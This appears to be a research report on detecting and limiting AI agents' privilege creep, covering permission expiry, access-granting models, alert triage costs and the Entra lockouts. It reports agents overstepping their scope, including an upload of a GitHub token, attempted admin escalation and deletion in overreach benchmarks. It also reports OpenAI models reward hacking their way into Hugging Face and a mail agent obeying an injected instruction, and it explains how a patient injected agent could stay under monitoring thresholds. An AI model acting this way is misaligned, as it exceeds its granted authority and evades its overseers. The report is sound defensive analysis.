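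An approval deserves more weight if the person had to consider a description of the change. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They will reject some plans over taste rather than safety, but the rejections show that people read the plans. For the invoicing agent, a click on "allow" for one of many prompts that afternoon should barely change an analyst's estimate, while a change record that the head of finance wrote and remembers should change it much more.

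### Overreach with no attacker

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents acted on their own initiative in ways users hadn't intended. One agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change the structure of a production database. In a later case, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and auto mode blocked the agent when it tried to assign a role with full administrative control. In an activity log, the agent's attempt could easily be mistaken for an intruder trying to escalate privileges.

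Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measured overreach in 500 scenarios with harmless requests and no attacker. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish, a few project files and the only copy of a set of production passwords. An agent that deletes everything completes the request but destroys the passwords. With auto mode and similar checks switched off, Claude Code overreached in 17.1% of a set of paired scenarios when the prompt didn't state what the user consented to, and in none when it did.

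Yang and colleagues found the same pattern. When they reran AmPermBench's tasks with the scope stated, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Qu and colleagues consider it a flaw in a test to state the scope, because the agent no longer has to infer the limits. But stating the scope is an easy precaution for a company that wants its agents to stay within their role.

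The software around the model also made a large difference. OpenHands, an agent framework that stops to ask whether it should continue, overreached in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. The rates for Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI ranged from 5.4% to 27.7%. *SNARE* (2026), which searches for scenarios that bring out overreach, reports it in 19.51% of harmless tasks. Both benchmarks deliberately tempt the agent to overreach, so these are not rates for everyday work. But they are a reason not to assume that an attacker is responsible whenever an agent acts outside its role.

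### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines. The intruder then collected credentials, gained higher privileges and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The actions came from many short-lived computing environments, with control channels on public services.

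Hugging Face, which uses a language model to sort its security alerts, found the intrusion by correlating several signals, as no single alert had exposed it. Its own AI agents then reconstructed the timeline from more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous system was involved, but not which model it used or who was behind it. The company closed the entry points, revoked credentials, rebuilt machines and reported the incident to law enforcement.

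Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills in an environment meant to be isolated, with some safeguards switched off. The models were trying to get the answers to the test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's later technical report classifies this as reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the test's designers didn't intend.

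Hugging Face had to replace the stolen credentials whether an attacker or an overreaching agent was responsible, so the distinction didn't affect its immediate response. It mattered a great deal to OpenAI, which had to stop the evaluation and later shut down the research model. In the invoicing example, a new network address pointed to an attack because an overreaching agent kept running on its usual server. That assumption fails here, because these agents reached Hugging Face from many unfamiliar places. A new address is good evidence against overreach only when the agent can't work from elsewhere.

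OpenAI's alerts show how a correct explanation can end an inquiry too early. On 27 June, before this intrusion, a monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders correctly traced it to a hacking evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. The evaluation was authorised, but the agents could still have been doing things it didn't allow. On 19 July, another alert flagged unusual calls to identity-related services, and by the next day OpenAI had found the connection to Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

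Checking actions against the assigned task might have helped. OpenAI uses an automatic review system in its products but had not used it in this evaluation. It later ran the system on some of the recorded runs and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew these runs were bad and gives no false-positive rate.

Hugging Face also ran into a false alarm when it sent the intruder's commands to commercial AI models for analysis. The providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests, and Hugging Face had to use an openly available model on its own machines.

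### When the request is the problem

A check against the user's request assumes that the user is entitled to make it. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access different defences leave open, found that auto mode allowed every call the researchers presented when the instruction was in the user's message. This largely follows from the design, because the classifier treats the user's messages as authority. If an intruder takes over the user's account, the intruder's requests carry the same authority. A thief who copies the agent's token, as in the Drift break-in, doesn't use the agent, so the classifier never receives the calls.

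Since August, Anthropic has listed sending code or secrets to outside parties among the actions the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Companies can add their own rules of this kind. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health told Vorwerck that he had configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

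Requests that widen a little each week are harder to catch. If each of the invoicing agent's new duties arrives as a separate request, that request authorises the calls that follow, so a classifier that starts afresh each session has no basis for blocking them. Shavit's check failed against gradual takeovers for the same reason.

The company therefore needs a standard that the person making the request can't change. Yang and colleagues suggest that the permitted scope could be set in a lasting policy rather than in each request. For the invoicing agent, the policy might allow customer invoices and reminders but exclude supplier records and payments. A request to update the supplier register would then fail, whether it came from the finance team or the thief, until the policy's owner changed the policy. The owner could also check the new duty against those already allowed.

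This creates extra decisions for honest teams. The invoicing agent would need three policy changes in eight weeks if the policy initially covered only the ledger. A company with 200 agents growing at that pace would have about 15 changes to consider every working day, enough for the owners to start approving them by habit. The policy would also keep growing unless the company set an expiry date for each addition.

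## CreepScope: taking back permissions an agent no longer needs

A policy that only gains entries leaves an agent with every permission it has ever needed. A company can instead take each permission back when the work that justified it ends. This limits what an attacker can do, and nobody has to interpret the agent's behaviour. If the invoicing agent's payment permission lapses after the March quarter closes, a thief who steals its token in May can't prepare a payment without first regaining that permission. If the agent's job has really grown, somebody has to request the permission again, and the request leaves a record.

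Few systems work this way. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which identities on several cloud platforms used only 1% of their permissions. Research on agents has a similar gap. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviews 435 works on the memories, permissions and other records that agents keep between sessions, and finds more work on accumulating and retrieving these records than on giving them up.

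Companies usually grant access by role because nobody could reset a human employee's permissions for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents remove this obstacle. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the necessary permissions when somebody assigns the work. Withholding a credential protects even against a very capable agent, because it doesn't depend on how the agent reasons.

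### Counting leftover permissions

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, measure how much unnecessary access an agent has while it works. They divide a task into $T$ steps. At step $t$, $A_t$ is the set of permissions the agent could use just before its call, and $P_t^*$ is the smallest set that the step requires. The total excess exposure, which they call Capability-Step Exposure, is

$$\text{CSE} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} |A_t \setminus P_t^*|$$

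Each term counts the permissions that are available at step $t$ but not needed for it. An unnecessary permission adds one to the total for each step it remains available.

A permission can be unnecessary because its turn hasn't come yet, because the agent has finished with it, or because the task never needs it. Only leftovers from finished steps are privilege creep, so Yu and colleagues count them separately as stale-after-use exposure:

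$$\text{SCE} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} |(A_t \setminus P_{t:}^*) \cap H_t|$$

Here $P_{t:}^*$ is everything the task needs from step $t$ onwards, and $H_t$ is everything that earlier steps needed. Another measure, residual privilege debt, is the number of permissions still available after the task ends.

Their example is an agent that reads a file, changes a configuration and sends a message, using a different permission for each step. The table shows the number of unnecessary permissions under three policies:

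| Step | All granted at the start | Added as needed and kept | Each expires after its step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Configure | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Send | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total excess exposure | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Stale-after-use exposure | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Permissions left at the end | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Adding permissions as needed halves the total, but privilege creep stays the same. Under both policies that let permissions last, the read permission is left over at the second step, and the read and configure permissions are left over at the third. The invoicing agent's company already follows the middle policy, since it adds permissions as duties arrive and never takes them back.

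If a task has $n$ steps that each need a different permission, total exposure is $n(n-1)$ when the agent gets every permission at the start and half that when it gets them as needed. Doubling the number of steps therefore roughly quadruples the exposure.

### Twelve workflows and one mailbox

Yu and colleagues then compared four policies on 12 workflows they had constructed, covering storage, communication and cloud operations. The broadest policy gave the agent every permission listed for its field of work. These are the averages:

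| Policy | Total excess exposure | Stale-after-use exposure | Permissions left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the field | 117.33 | 13 | 22.33 |
| Everything the task needs, from the start | 26 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Added as needed and kept | 13 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Each expires after its step | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the broadest policy, permissions the task never needed account for 91.33 of the 117.33. A company can remove most of the excess by limiting each agent to what its task requires, but the same 13 units of privilege creep remain until it also revokes permissions after use.

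The figures follow from how the researchers built the workflows. Each has four to seven steps, and each step needs one new permission. With equal numbers of workflows of each length, the formula gives an average of (12 + 20 + 30 + 42) / 4 = 26, and half of that is 13. The figure of 117.33 depends on how many permissions the researchers listed for each field. The experiment confirms that the measures work as intended, but it doesn't show how much excess access real agents have.

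The second experiment used a language model, Qwen2 7B, as an agent in a simulated mailbox. The agent had to read a message, draft a reply, send the approved reply and archive the original. In half of the 24 runs, a delivery receipt that arrived after the reply contained an instruction to send a second message to an outside address.

The agent tried to obey in all 12 of those runs. The message went out in all 9 runs under the three lasting policies and in none of the 3 under the expiring one. The agent completed its real task in all 24 runs. The three runs under each policy produced the same sequence of actions, so they are closer to one observation per policy than to three independent ones.

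Expiry worked here because the injected instruction arrived after the agent had finished sending. If it had arrived one step earlier, the agent would still have had permission to send. In general, the software checks only the name of a permission and doesn't limit which files or recipients it covers.

The expiring policy also used the researchers' answer key to determine exactly what each step needed, so Yu and colleagues call its result an upper bound. No real system has such a key, and the study's workflows contain none of the retries, branches or repeated steps that would make one hard to write. The study also excludes stolen credentials, so it doesn't test the kind of attack that hit Drift's customers.

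### Pincer: a second model that grants access

*Pincer* (Rathee, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the answer key with a second language model, called a digital twin. At the start of each task, the agent can see the names of files but can't open them. When it needs a file, it requests access from the twin. If the twin approves, the operating system lets the agent open the file, and Pincer revokes the access when the task ends. The operating system checks every attempt to open a file, so the agent can't get around the twin by hiding a forbidden file access inside a harmless-looking script.

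The twin votes three times on each request, and all three votes must be in favour:

- One vote uses the user's current and past requests and a record of which files earlier tasks used. Random codes replace the file names, so an attacker can't win the vote by calling a planted file "taxreturn2025-corrected.txt".
- Another vote also takes into account the file's contents and the agent's reason for wanting it. An attacker may control both, so this vote can only block a request that the others would allow.
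- The remaining vote compares the request with an estimate of the necessary files, which the twin makes when the user's first request arrives.

The early estimate guards against gradual expansion of permissions. Suppose a user asks the agent to read a list of pending changes and apply them to a program, and an attacker has added an extra job to the list. Each new file the agent requests may look like a sensible next step. The estimate was made before the agent read the list, so it serves much like the frozen reference for a baseline.

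Rathee and colleagues tested Pincer on invented work histories for a software developer and a litigator, with 138 attacks and 161 harmless tasks. The table covers only cases in which the agent actually requested the file in question:

| System deciding on access | Developer: malicious requests granted | Developer: legitimate requests granted | Litigator: malicious requests granted | Litigator: legitimate requests granted |
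|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with general safety instructions | 48.9% | 98.1% | 30.9% | 93.7% |
| File policy fixed at the start of the task | 63.5% | 91.3% | 16.0% | 98.1% |
| Pincer | 28.4% | 89.7% | 8.1% | 90.9% |

Pincer granted far fewer malicious requests than the alternatives, but it still granted more than a quarter of them in the developer's case. The developer's and litigator's cases used different language models, so the better results for the litigator may have little to do with legal work.

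Access lasts for the whole task, so within each task Pincer adds permissions as needed and keeps them. The mail agent would still have had such a task-long permission when the fake receipt arrived. The twin's history also includes every earlier access, whoever approved it, so a mistaken grant could become a precedent, much as poisoned data can shift a baseline.

Pincer used two to three times as many tokens as the alternatives, which themselves used roughly two to five times as many as an agent with no access checks. Rathee and colleagues expect to reduce Pincer's token use by handling several requests at once and summarising the history.

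### Elastic privilege: putting a price on access

Parkinson and colleagues propose a different way to decide when an agent should get and lose access. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow others, each for a limited time, from a larger set that its owner has defined. In their example, the agent can borrow permission to read one code repository for up to 60 minutes and to write to it for up to 20.

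Borrowing uses up a budget at a rate of

$$\rho = s \sum_g h_g w_g$$

units per minute. For each borrowed permission $g$, $w_g$ is its power, such as 1 for reading and 3 for writing. The factor $h_g$ rises if the agent has made many recent requests. The multiplier $s$ rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination, in this case untrusted content, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. With one of the three, $s$ is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system refuses the third whatever the budget.

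The agent can see these prices, which are meant to encourage it to choose a less powerful tool. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 11 models in which six chose a tool with more privilege than they needed in over 30% of cases. In their own example, an agent repairing a program first borrows permission to read the code, asks for write access only when it has found the fault, and returns both after 12 minutes. This costs 93 units, whereas borrowing both from the start for 20 minutes would cost 240.

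In one worked example of an attack, an agent summarising public comments reads an injected instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows read access to one more private repository each minute, and the charge rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. After eight repositories, it doesn't have enough budget left for a ninth. The owner gets a single request for access to 22 private repositories during a task that should need none. About ten minutes later, the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight.

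The budget alone would not have prevented a theft. The agent had access to each repository for 11 to 18 minutes, while the thief at Cloudflare needed less than four minutes to export the support cases. The forbidden combination rule stopped the agent from publishing the code. It still applied after the loans had expired, because the agent might have kept what it had read.

The example is a small simulation with settings that Parkinson and colleagues chose for illustration. They haven't tested whether models respond to the prices. The limits hold only if every route to a resource goes through the system that lends permissions. A vendor's server with its own stored token, as in the Drift case, would bypass that system.

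### Interrupted work and repeated requests

Revoking access too early blocks legitimate work. Pincer refused 10.3% of the developer's legitimate requests. If a task needed five files and each request independently had that chance of refusal, the agent would get all five on the first attempt only 58% of the time. The twin can refer a repeated refusal to the user, which lets the task continue but gives the user another prompt to answer.

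Elastic privilege can also block legitimate work. A developer who wants to move private code into a public project needs the combination the rule forbids, so the owner has to approve an exception. An injected agent could also deliberately use up the budget, leaving none for the real task.

The number of renewals depends heavily on how often the agent uses a permission. Suppose the invoicing agent prepares payments on one day at the end of each quarter. If the permission lapses after 30 days without use, it is available for about 120 days a year, compared with four days if it lasts only one day. Both settings require four requests a year, so the shorter one creates no extra work for the finance team.

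The mailbox is different because the agent uses it every working day. A one-day limit would require about 250 renewals a year, and a thief would still find the permission available on any working day. Short limits are most useful for powerful permissions that an agent rarely needs. If a company applied a one-day limit to nine permissions for each of 200 agents, it could have 1,800 renewals a day, and the people approving them would soon do so by habit.

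Automatic renewal avoids the extra approvals but may remove the protection that expiry provides. The portal in the invoicing example granted the thief's permissions and would renew them too. Drift's access tokens also expired, but an attacker who also holds the refresh token can use it to get new ones.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes separating the credential that identifies an agent from its authority to act, which the system would issue only after checking the user, the policy and the requested call. Renewing the invoicing agent's authority could require an open task that the finance team had created under its own login, which a thief with only the agent's token couldn't supply. According to the paper, the industry still lacks a widely adopted way to describe approved purposes so that the systems holding the data can enforce them.

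### Additions that are all in use

Expiry removes permissions an agent has stopped using, but it doesn't stop a role from growing. If the invoicing agent uses all nine of its permissions every week, none will lapse, even though nobody decided that one agent should have all nine.

Elastic privilege could make such growth permanent, because the system suggests adding a permission to an agent's starting set if the agent has borrowed it in enough recent tasks. Parkinson and colleagues leave the decision to the owner and warn that a series of reasonable additions can still give an agent too much access. An intruder who regularly borrows a permission would create the same borrowing pattern as a team with a new duty.

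A rule about forbidden combinations addresses this more directly. The company could forbid the invoicing agent to both change a supplier's bank details and prepare a payment, for example by giving the two jobs to separate agents. The rule has to apply permanently, not just within a session, because the new account number remains in the supplier register after the session ends and the agent could pay it the next day.

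### What official guidance asks for

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend much of this in joint guidance published on 1 May 2026. They say that credentials should expire when the job is complete, that organisations should revoke extra rights as soon as a subtask ends, and that high-impact actions should require credentials issued at the time of use. They also warn against checking permissions only when an agent starts up, because an attacker can exploit an old approval that no longer applies.

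The agencies tell operators to log changes in identity and privilege and to audit them regularly for drift, impersonation and misconfiguration, but they don't specify how often. They also recommend using separate agents for different functions, and say that agents should not be able to modify their own privileges. The invoicing company's portal comes close to breaking this last rule, because it automatically grants requests made under the agent's identity.

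The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and they plan a practice guide with worked implementations. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has also proposed sets of security controls for single-agent and multi-agent systems.

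### New signals, and a remaining blind spot

Expiring permissions give a monitor more evidence, because an intruder who wants lapsed access must request it, and the system may refuse. Pincer's results for the developer give a rough idea of how strongly a refusal suggests an attack. Pincer refused 71.6% of malicious requests and 10.3% of legitimate ones, so a refusal multiplies the odds of an attack by about 7. Even so, if one request in 1,000 is malicious, fewer than 1% of refusals involve an attack.

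The context of a request can be much more informative. If an agent requests access to 22 private repositories while summarising public comments, the request is hard to explain as honest work. Parkinson and colleagues recommend showing the owner the system's record of the task and the requested permissions, because an injected instruction could control the agent's own explanation. Renewals can also help, since an analyst can ask why an agent keeps renewing a permission after its team has closed the task.

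Honest agents also produce bursts of requests, for example when they retry after a temporary fault, and a patient attacker can avoid bursts. With the settings in Parkinson and colleagues' example, borrowing one private repository an hour uses about 3.25 units of the budget a minute, while the budget refills at 5 units a minute, so an injected agent could read all 48 of the user's private repositories in two days without needing the owner's approval. The log would contain all 48 requests, but somebody would have to count them over the whole two days.

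Expiry doesn't help detect misuse of a permission that the agent currently needs. At the end of the quarter, the invoicing agent has permission to prepare payments because its work requires it. If a thief then uses that permission to pay a fraudulent account, there is no new request, refusal or renewal to notice. To catch the payment, the company has to check the account number, for example against supplier details that the agent can't edit.

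## What a false alarm costs: the Entra lockouts of April 2025

On Saturday 19 April 2025, administrators at many organisations found that Microsoft Entra had marked users' credentials as leaked and locked those users out. Microsoft had accidentally set off the alerts while correcting another mistake. The episode shows what can happen when a monitoring system acts on an alert before anyone has checked it. The locked accounts belonged to people, but Entra can now automatically block AI agents on the same principle.

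### A sensible precaution with a false alert attached

BleepingComputer's *Microsoft Entra account lockouts caused by user token logging mishap* quotes the explanation Microsoft gave its customers. On 18 April, Microsoft discovered that its internal logs contained some users' short-lived refresh tokens, when they should have held only information about the tokens. It invalidated the tokens as a precaution and, in doing so, "inadvertently generated alerts" that the users' credentials might be compromised. Microsoft had no indication of unauthorised access to the tokens.

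Invalidating the tokens should only have made people sign in again, but the alerts led to lockouts. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* quotes an administrator whose users went "from zero to high" risk with no other detection against them. A Microsoft engineer told another administrator that a Conditional Access policy had blocked the accounts. The policy presumably worked as configured, but the risk level it acted on was wrong.

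Microsoft dated the alerts to between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on 20 April, which is probably a day late. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) includes an entry from one company's audit log that dates the revocation to 05:01 UTC on 19 April. The entry lists an app called MACE Credential Revocation as the program responsible. The app had appeared in the company's Entra account less than a minute earlier, and many administrators blamed its launch. Their explanation is compatible with Microsoft's if Microsoft used the app to invalidate the tokens.

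The scale of the lockouts is uncertain. Microsoft wrote that the logging error affected "a small percentage of users". The larger figures come from anonymous Reddit posts that BleepingComputer collected in its first report. One security provider said it had received over 20,000 notifications about its customers overnight, and an administrator at an IT-services firm said about a third of the firm's accounts were locked.

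Administrators soon had reasons to doubt the alerts. The accounts had unique passwords and a second login factor, and there were no suspicious sign-ins. According to Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts*, the lockouts even hit people who sign in without a password. But Microsoft's service health page showed no problem with Entra, and Microsoft told one customer that the cause was a regional outage. Each company therefore had to work out for itself whether it was under attack.

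Users could regain access by resetting their passwords, or an administrator could mark them as safe. Petri advised administrators to check when each account's risk had last changed and to clear only the accounts affected by this incident. A mass false alarm can hide a real one. If a company has 300 flagged users and two of their passwords really were stolen, an administrator who clears the whole list lets both intruders back in.

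### The same response applied to an agent

A person who can't log in notices immediately. The writer at Office 365 for IT Pros regained access by resetting the password. An agent usually can't restore its own access. If it depends on a refresh token, as Drift did, even invalidating that token, the harmless part of Microsoft's precaution, would stop the agent until an administrator reconnected it.

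Suppose a false alert suspends the invoicing agent for 60 hours, from Friday evening to Monday morning. At 1,600 calls a day, it misses about 4,000 calls. No reminders go out, and the payment platform receives nothing to pay. A second agent that forecasts the company's cash from the ledger keeps running on Friday's figures. This may be worse than if it had stopped too, because nobody sees an error. If the suspension began between two steps of a payment, somebody has to find out which step finished, or the restarted agent may prepare the same payment twice.

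One false alarm can also lead to others. Other agents that need the ledger updated may keep retrying, and their extra sign-ins and failed attempts resemble two of the events Entra counts against an agent. A faulty detection can also suspend every agent built from the same template at once, including the company's backup.

One protection is a cap on automatic suspensions. For example, after five suspensions in an hour, the system would need a person's approval to suspend a sixth agent. The cap would also slow the response to a real mass theft like the one at Salesloft, so it is safe only if someone is available to give that approval, even at weekends.

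### When stopping the agent is worth it

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) treats the sorting of alerts as a cost-sensitive decision, because a missed attack and a needless investigation don't cost the same. The simplest version of that decision needs three quantities. Let $p$ be the probability of an attack, $C$ the cost of stopping honest work and $L$ the loss that stopping the agent would avert. Stopping the agent saves $pL$ on average and costs $(1-p)C$, so it is worthwhile when $pL > (1-p)C$, which rearranges to

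$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

Suppose stopping the agent costs \$20,000 if it is honest and averts a loss of \$1,000,000 if it isn't. The threshold is then 20,000 / 1,020,000, or about 2%. For a review that costs \$100, it is about 0.01%. (The company pays for the review even if there is an attack, so the exact threshold is $C/L$, but the difference is negligible at this size.) All the dollar figures in these examples are invented.

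$C$ has to include the losses to every process that depends on the agent. If the invoicing agent's own idle time costs \$2,000 and nine other processes each lose as much while they wait, the total is \$20,000, and the threshold rises from 0.2% to 2%. An owner who counts only the agent's own idle time will suspend it too readily.

$L$ includes only the loss the company can still prevent. If a thief has already copied most of the data and stopping the agent would prevent only \$50,000 of further loss, the threshold rises to almost 29%.

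A missing change record put the probability of an attack on the invoicing agent at about 0.5%, which justifies a review but not a suspension. A new network address raised it to about 9%, or odds of 95 to 999. Suspending the agent is then better than doing nothing if the suspension costs less than about \$95,000. It probably does on an ordinary day, but it may cost more at the close of a quarter, when stopping the agent could delay the accounts and hundreds of payments.

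### Responses between a log entry and a suspension

The threshold compares one response with doing nothing, but a company usually has several to choose from:

| Response | Cost if the agent is honest | Loss averted if it is an attack | Better than doing nothing above | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log in more detail | \$10 | \$20,000 | 0.05% | Switch off the extra logging |
| Ask the owner | \$100 | Up to \$1,000,000 | 0.01% | Nothing to undo |
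| Freeze the newest permissions | \$2,000 | \$600,000 | 0.3% | Restore the permissions |
| Suspend the agent | \$20,000 | \$1,000,000 | 2% | Restart it and repair interrupted work |

Logging has a higher threshold than asking, even though its false alarms do less harm, because it doesn't stop the theft. It mainly shortens the clean-up, for example by showing which records the thief read.

Suspension costs \$18,000 more than freezing and averts another \$400,000, so it is the better choice only if the probability of an attack is above 18,000 / 418,000, or about 4.3%. The decision therefore depends on whether the missing record and the new address are independent signals. If they are, the probability is 9% and the company should suspend the agent. If a rushed team explains both, the probability is about 2.3% and freezing is better.

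For the invoicing agent, a freeze would remove access to the payment platform but keep access to the ledger, mailbox and supplier register. If the new access was legitimate, the team would lose the agent's newest function for a few hours. But a freeze helps only if the attacker needs recently added access. It would not have helped against the theft through Drift, which used access that customers had approved long before.

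A company can also choose what to freeze by its consequences instead of its age. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action is recoverable and ask for more confirmation when it isn't. Similarly, a company that is unsure about the invoicing agent could let it read invoices and draft reminders but hold its emails and payments until somebody has checked them.

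### When asking the owner fails

For most alerts about growth, the best first step is to call the agent's owner. The call takes a few minutes, and the agent can keep working while it happens.

How reliable the owner's answer is depends on how the analyst asks. Suppose owners confirm 95% of honest expansions and mistakenly confirm 5% of attacks. A "yes" then divides the odds of an attack by 19, which lowers the invoicing agent's probability of attack from 9% to about 0.5%. If the analyst asks by email, and in 30% of attacks the intruder also controls the owner's account and answers "yes", the share of attacks that get a "yes" rises to 33.5%. The answer then divides the odds by less than three and leaves the probability at about 3%, high enough to keep the payment permissions frozen. The analyst should instead call a number from a source that the owner's account can't change.

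Sometimes there is nobody to call about an alarm. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says that it is often unclear who owns an agent and that many agents run on shared credentials or inherited permissions. If five teams share an account, each may assume that another requested the new access.

Owners can also start to answer by habit, as users do with permission prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity describe this approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to cause it. Microsoft argues that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. For growing agents, that would mean calling the owner about the payment platform, but perhaps not about another 50 reminders a day.

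### The hours behind the alerts

Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural monitoring, published a survey of security professionals in November 2026. In it, 46% said they couldn't establish safe baselines for agents (Geller, 2026, *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents*). About two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective at establishing them (Pogorelec, 2026, *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*). Roughly half keep baselines for agents, compared with 76.2% for user sign-ins.

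Even so, about 72% of respondents said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities than from people. This is hard to reconcile with the lower coverage, so some of these answers probably reflect confidence more than measured performance. The vendor also has an interest in reporting a gap that its products could fill.

Pogorelec reports that investigating unusual activity can take hours. The analyst may need to find out what somebody asked the agent to do, whose permissions it used and whether the action fitted the task. One security chief described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. In such a case the team may see the network traffic but be unable to tell which agent produced it.

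Simple alerts are much quicker to sort. *Cry Wolf* (2020) describes an experiment in which 51 people each sorted 50 alerts about "impossible travel", meaning logins from places too far apart for the time between them. The median participant finished in 15.6 minutes, or about 19 seconds per alert. Participants didn't have to find out who owned an account or what it was for.

Suppose a review of an agent takes three hours at \$100 an hour. At an attack rate of 0.1%, one of the detectors in the 2026 test raises 250 false alerts for each true one, so finding one attack costs about \$75,000. That is worth spending to prevent a loss of \$1,000,000, but the reviews also take about 750 hours, or 19 weeks of one analyst's time, and the attack will be over long before then. The threshold is calculated for each alert separately, so it doesn't account for the time each review takes away from other alerts.

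Most security teams already spend the bulk of their time reacting to alerts and gathering data by hand, according to *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution* (Woollacott, 2026). A 2025 Abnormal AI survey found that the average large company spends over 400 hours a year on false positives from email and data-loss tools alone. Fishbein warns that a team sized for today's volume of AI-related alerts will be too small within a quarter.

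Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, cite measurements from a security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Of these, 0.01% were real attacks and 49% were correct matches on activity with a legitimate business reason. At \$100 per review, checking every alert would break even if each attack threatened \$1,000,000, but it would cost at least \$2.4 million a day, so some alerts go unread. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) measures alert fatigue partly by the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision.

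Ranking the alerts helps. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, scored alerts in eight data sets by combining five clues, including how rare an alert is and how many different rules the same machine or user has triggered. Their ranking had an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for sorting by severity level. Their method needs no training data and very little computing power.

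The clue about different rules may not be reliable for agents. Uetz and colleagues reason that a harmless change usually triggers one rule, or very few, many times, while an attack with several steps triggers different ones. But one new duty can set off three of Entra's agent detections in the same week. The alerts will also be rare, because the agent has never done this work before. A ranking that relies on these clues could put legitimate growth near the top, so a company should first test it on a few known cases of such growth.

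### The cost of waiting for an answer

Attackers who use agents leave less time to call an owner. Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete*, describes an intrusion at an Argentine healthcare organisation that the security company CrowdStrike investigated. An attacker's agent changed tactics 29 seconds after defences blocked its first attempt. Seventeen minutes later, it had taken five scrambled passwords from the server that manages the network's logins. An owner in a one-hour meeting would have called back too late.

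Defenders are much slower. The training organisation SANS found that 68% of organisations detect identity attacks within 24 hours, but only 55% contain them in that time. About one in eight, then, detect an attack within a day but take longer to contain it.

A company can pause an agent briefly while it tries to reach the owner. Suppose that holding the invoicing agent's calls for an hour costs \$500 and would prevent \$200,000 of the loss in an attack. The pause is then worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above about 0.25%, so the missing change record alone would justify it. This works only if the agent can resume without losing or repeating anything, which a company should test in advance.

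Vendors are moving towards automatic action. In 2026, Abnormal AI was testing a "machine-speed response" with selected customers. The system contains threats immediately and logs every action. Faster containment raises $L$, because the company saves more of what an attacker could have taken. It also removes the time in which somebody might notice that the flagged accounts are fine, as administrators did in April 2025.

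### Alerts that never come back

Companies that tire of false alarms often switch off the alerts. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules, and counted the exclusions, which stop a rule from raising an alert in a particular circumstance. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection that covered a particular attack technique.

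The researchers suggest this is because people usually review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exclusion prevents that alert. These are shared public rules, and a company may manage its own more carefully, but the same thing can happen with any agent whose growth somebody has marked as safe. Suppose the finance team truthfully confirms in March that the invoicing agent should read the supplier register, and the analyst sets the monitor to ignore such reads. If a thief uses the agent's token to read the register in September, the monitor raises no alert because the exclusion, which was correct in March, still applies.

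*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) similarly criticises "always allow" buttons, which reduce fatigue but silently widen what the system trusts. If a company with 200 agents marks six changes per agent as safe each year, and these exclusions last as long as those in SigmaHQ, it will have more than 3,100 in force after three years.

A narrow exclusion does less harm than a broad one. If an exclusion covered the invoicing agent's reads of the supplier register only when they came from its usual server, the monitor could still flag a thief who connected from elsewhere, whereas an exclusion tied only to the agent's name would cover the thief too. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend first reviewing the exclusions that are both broad and easy for an ordinary program to satisfy. These made up 12.3% of the exclusions based on file paths.

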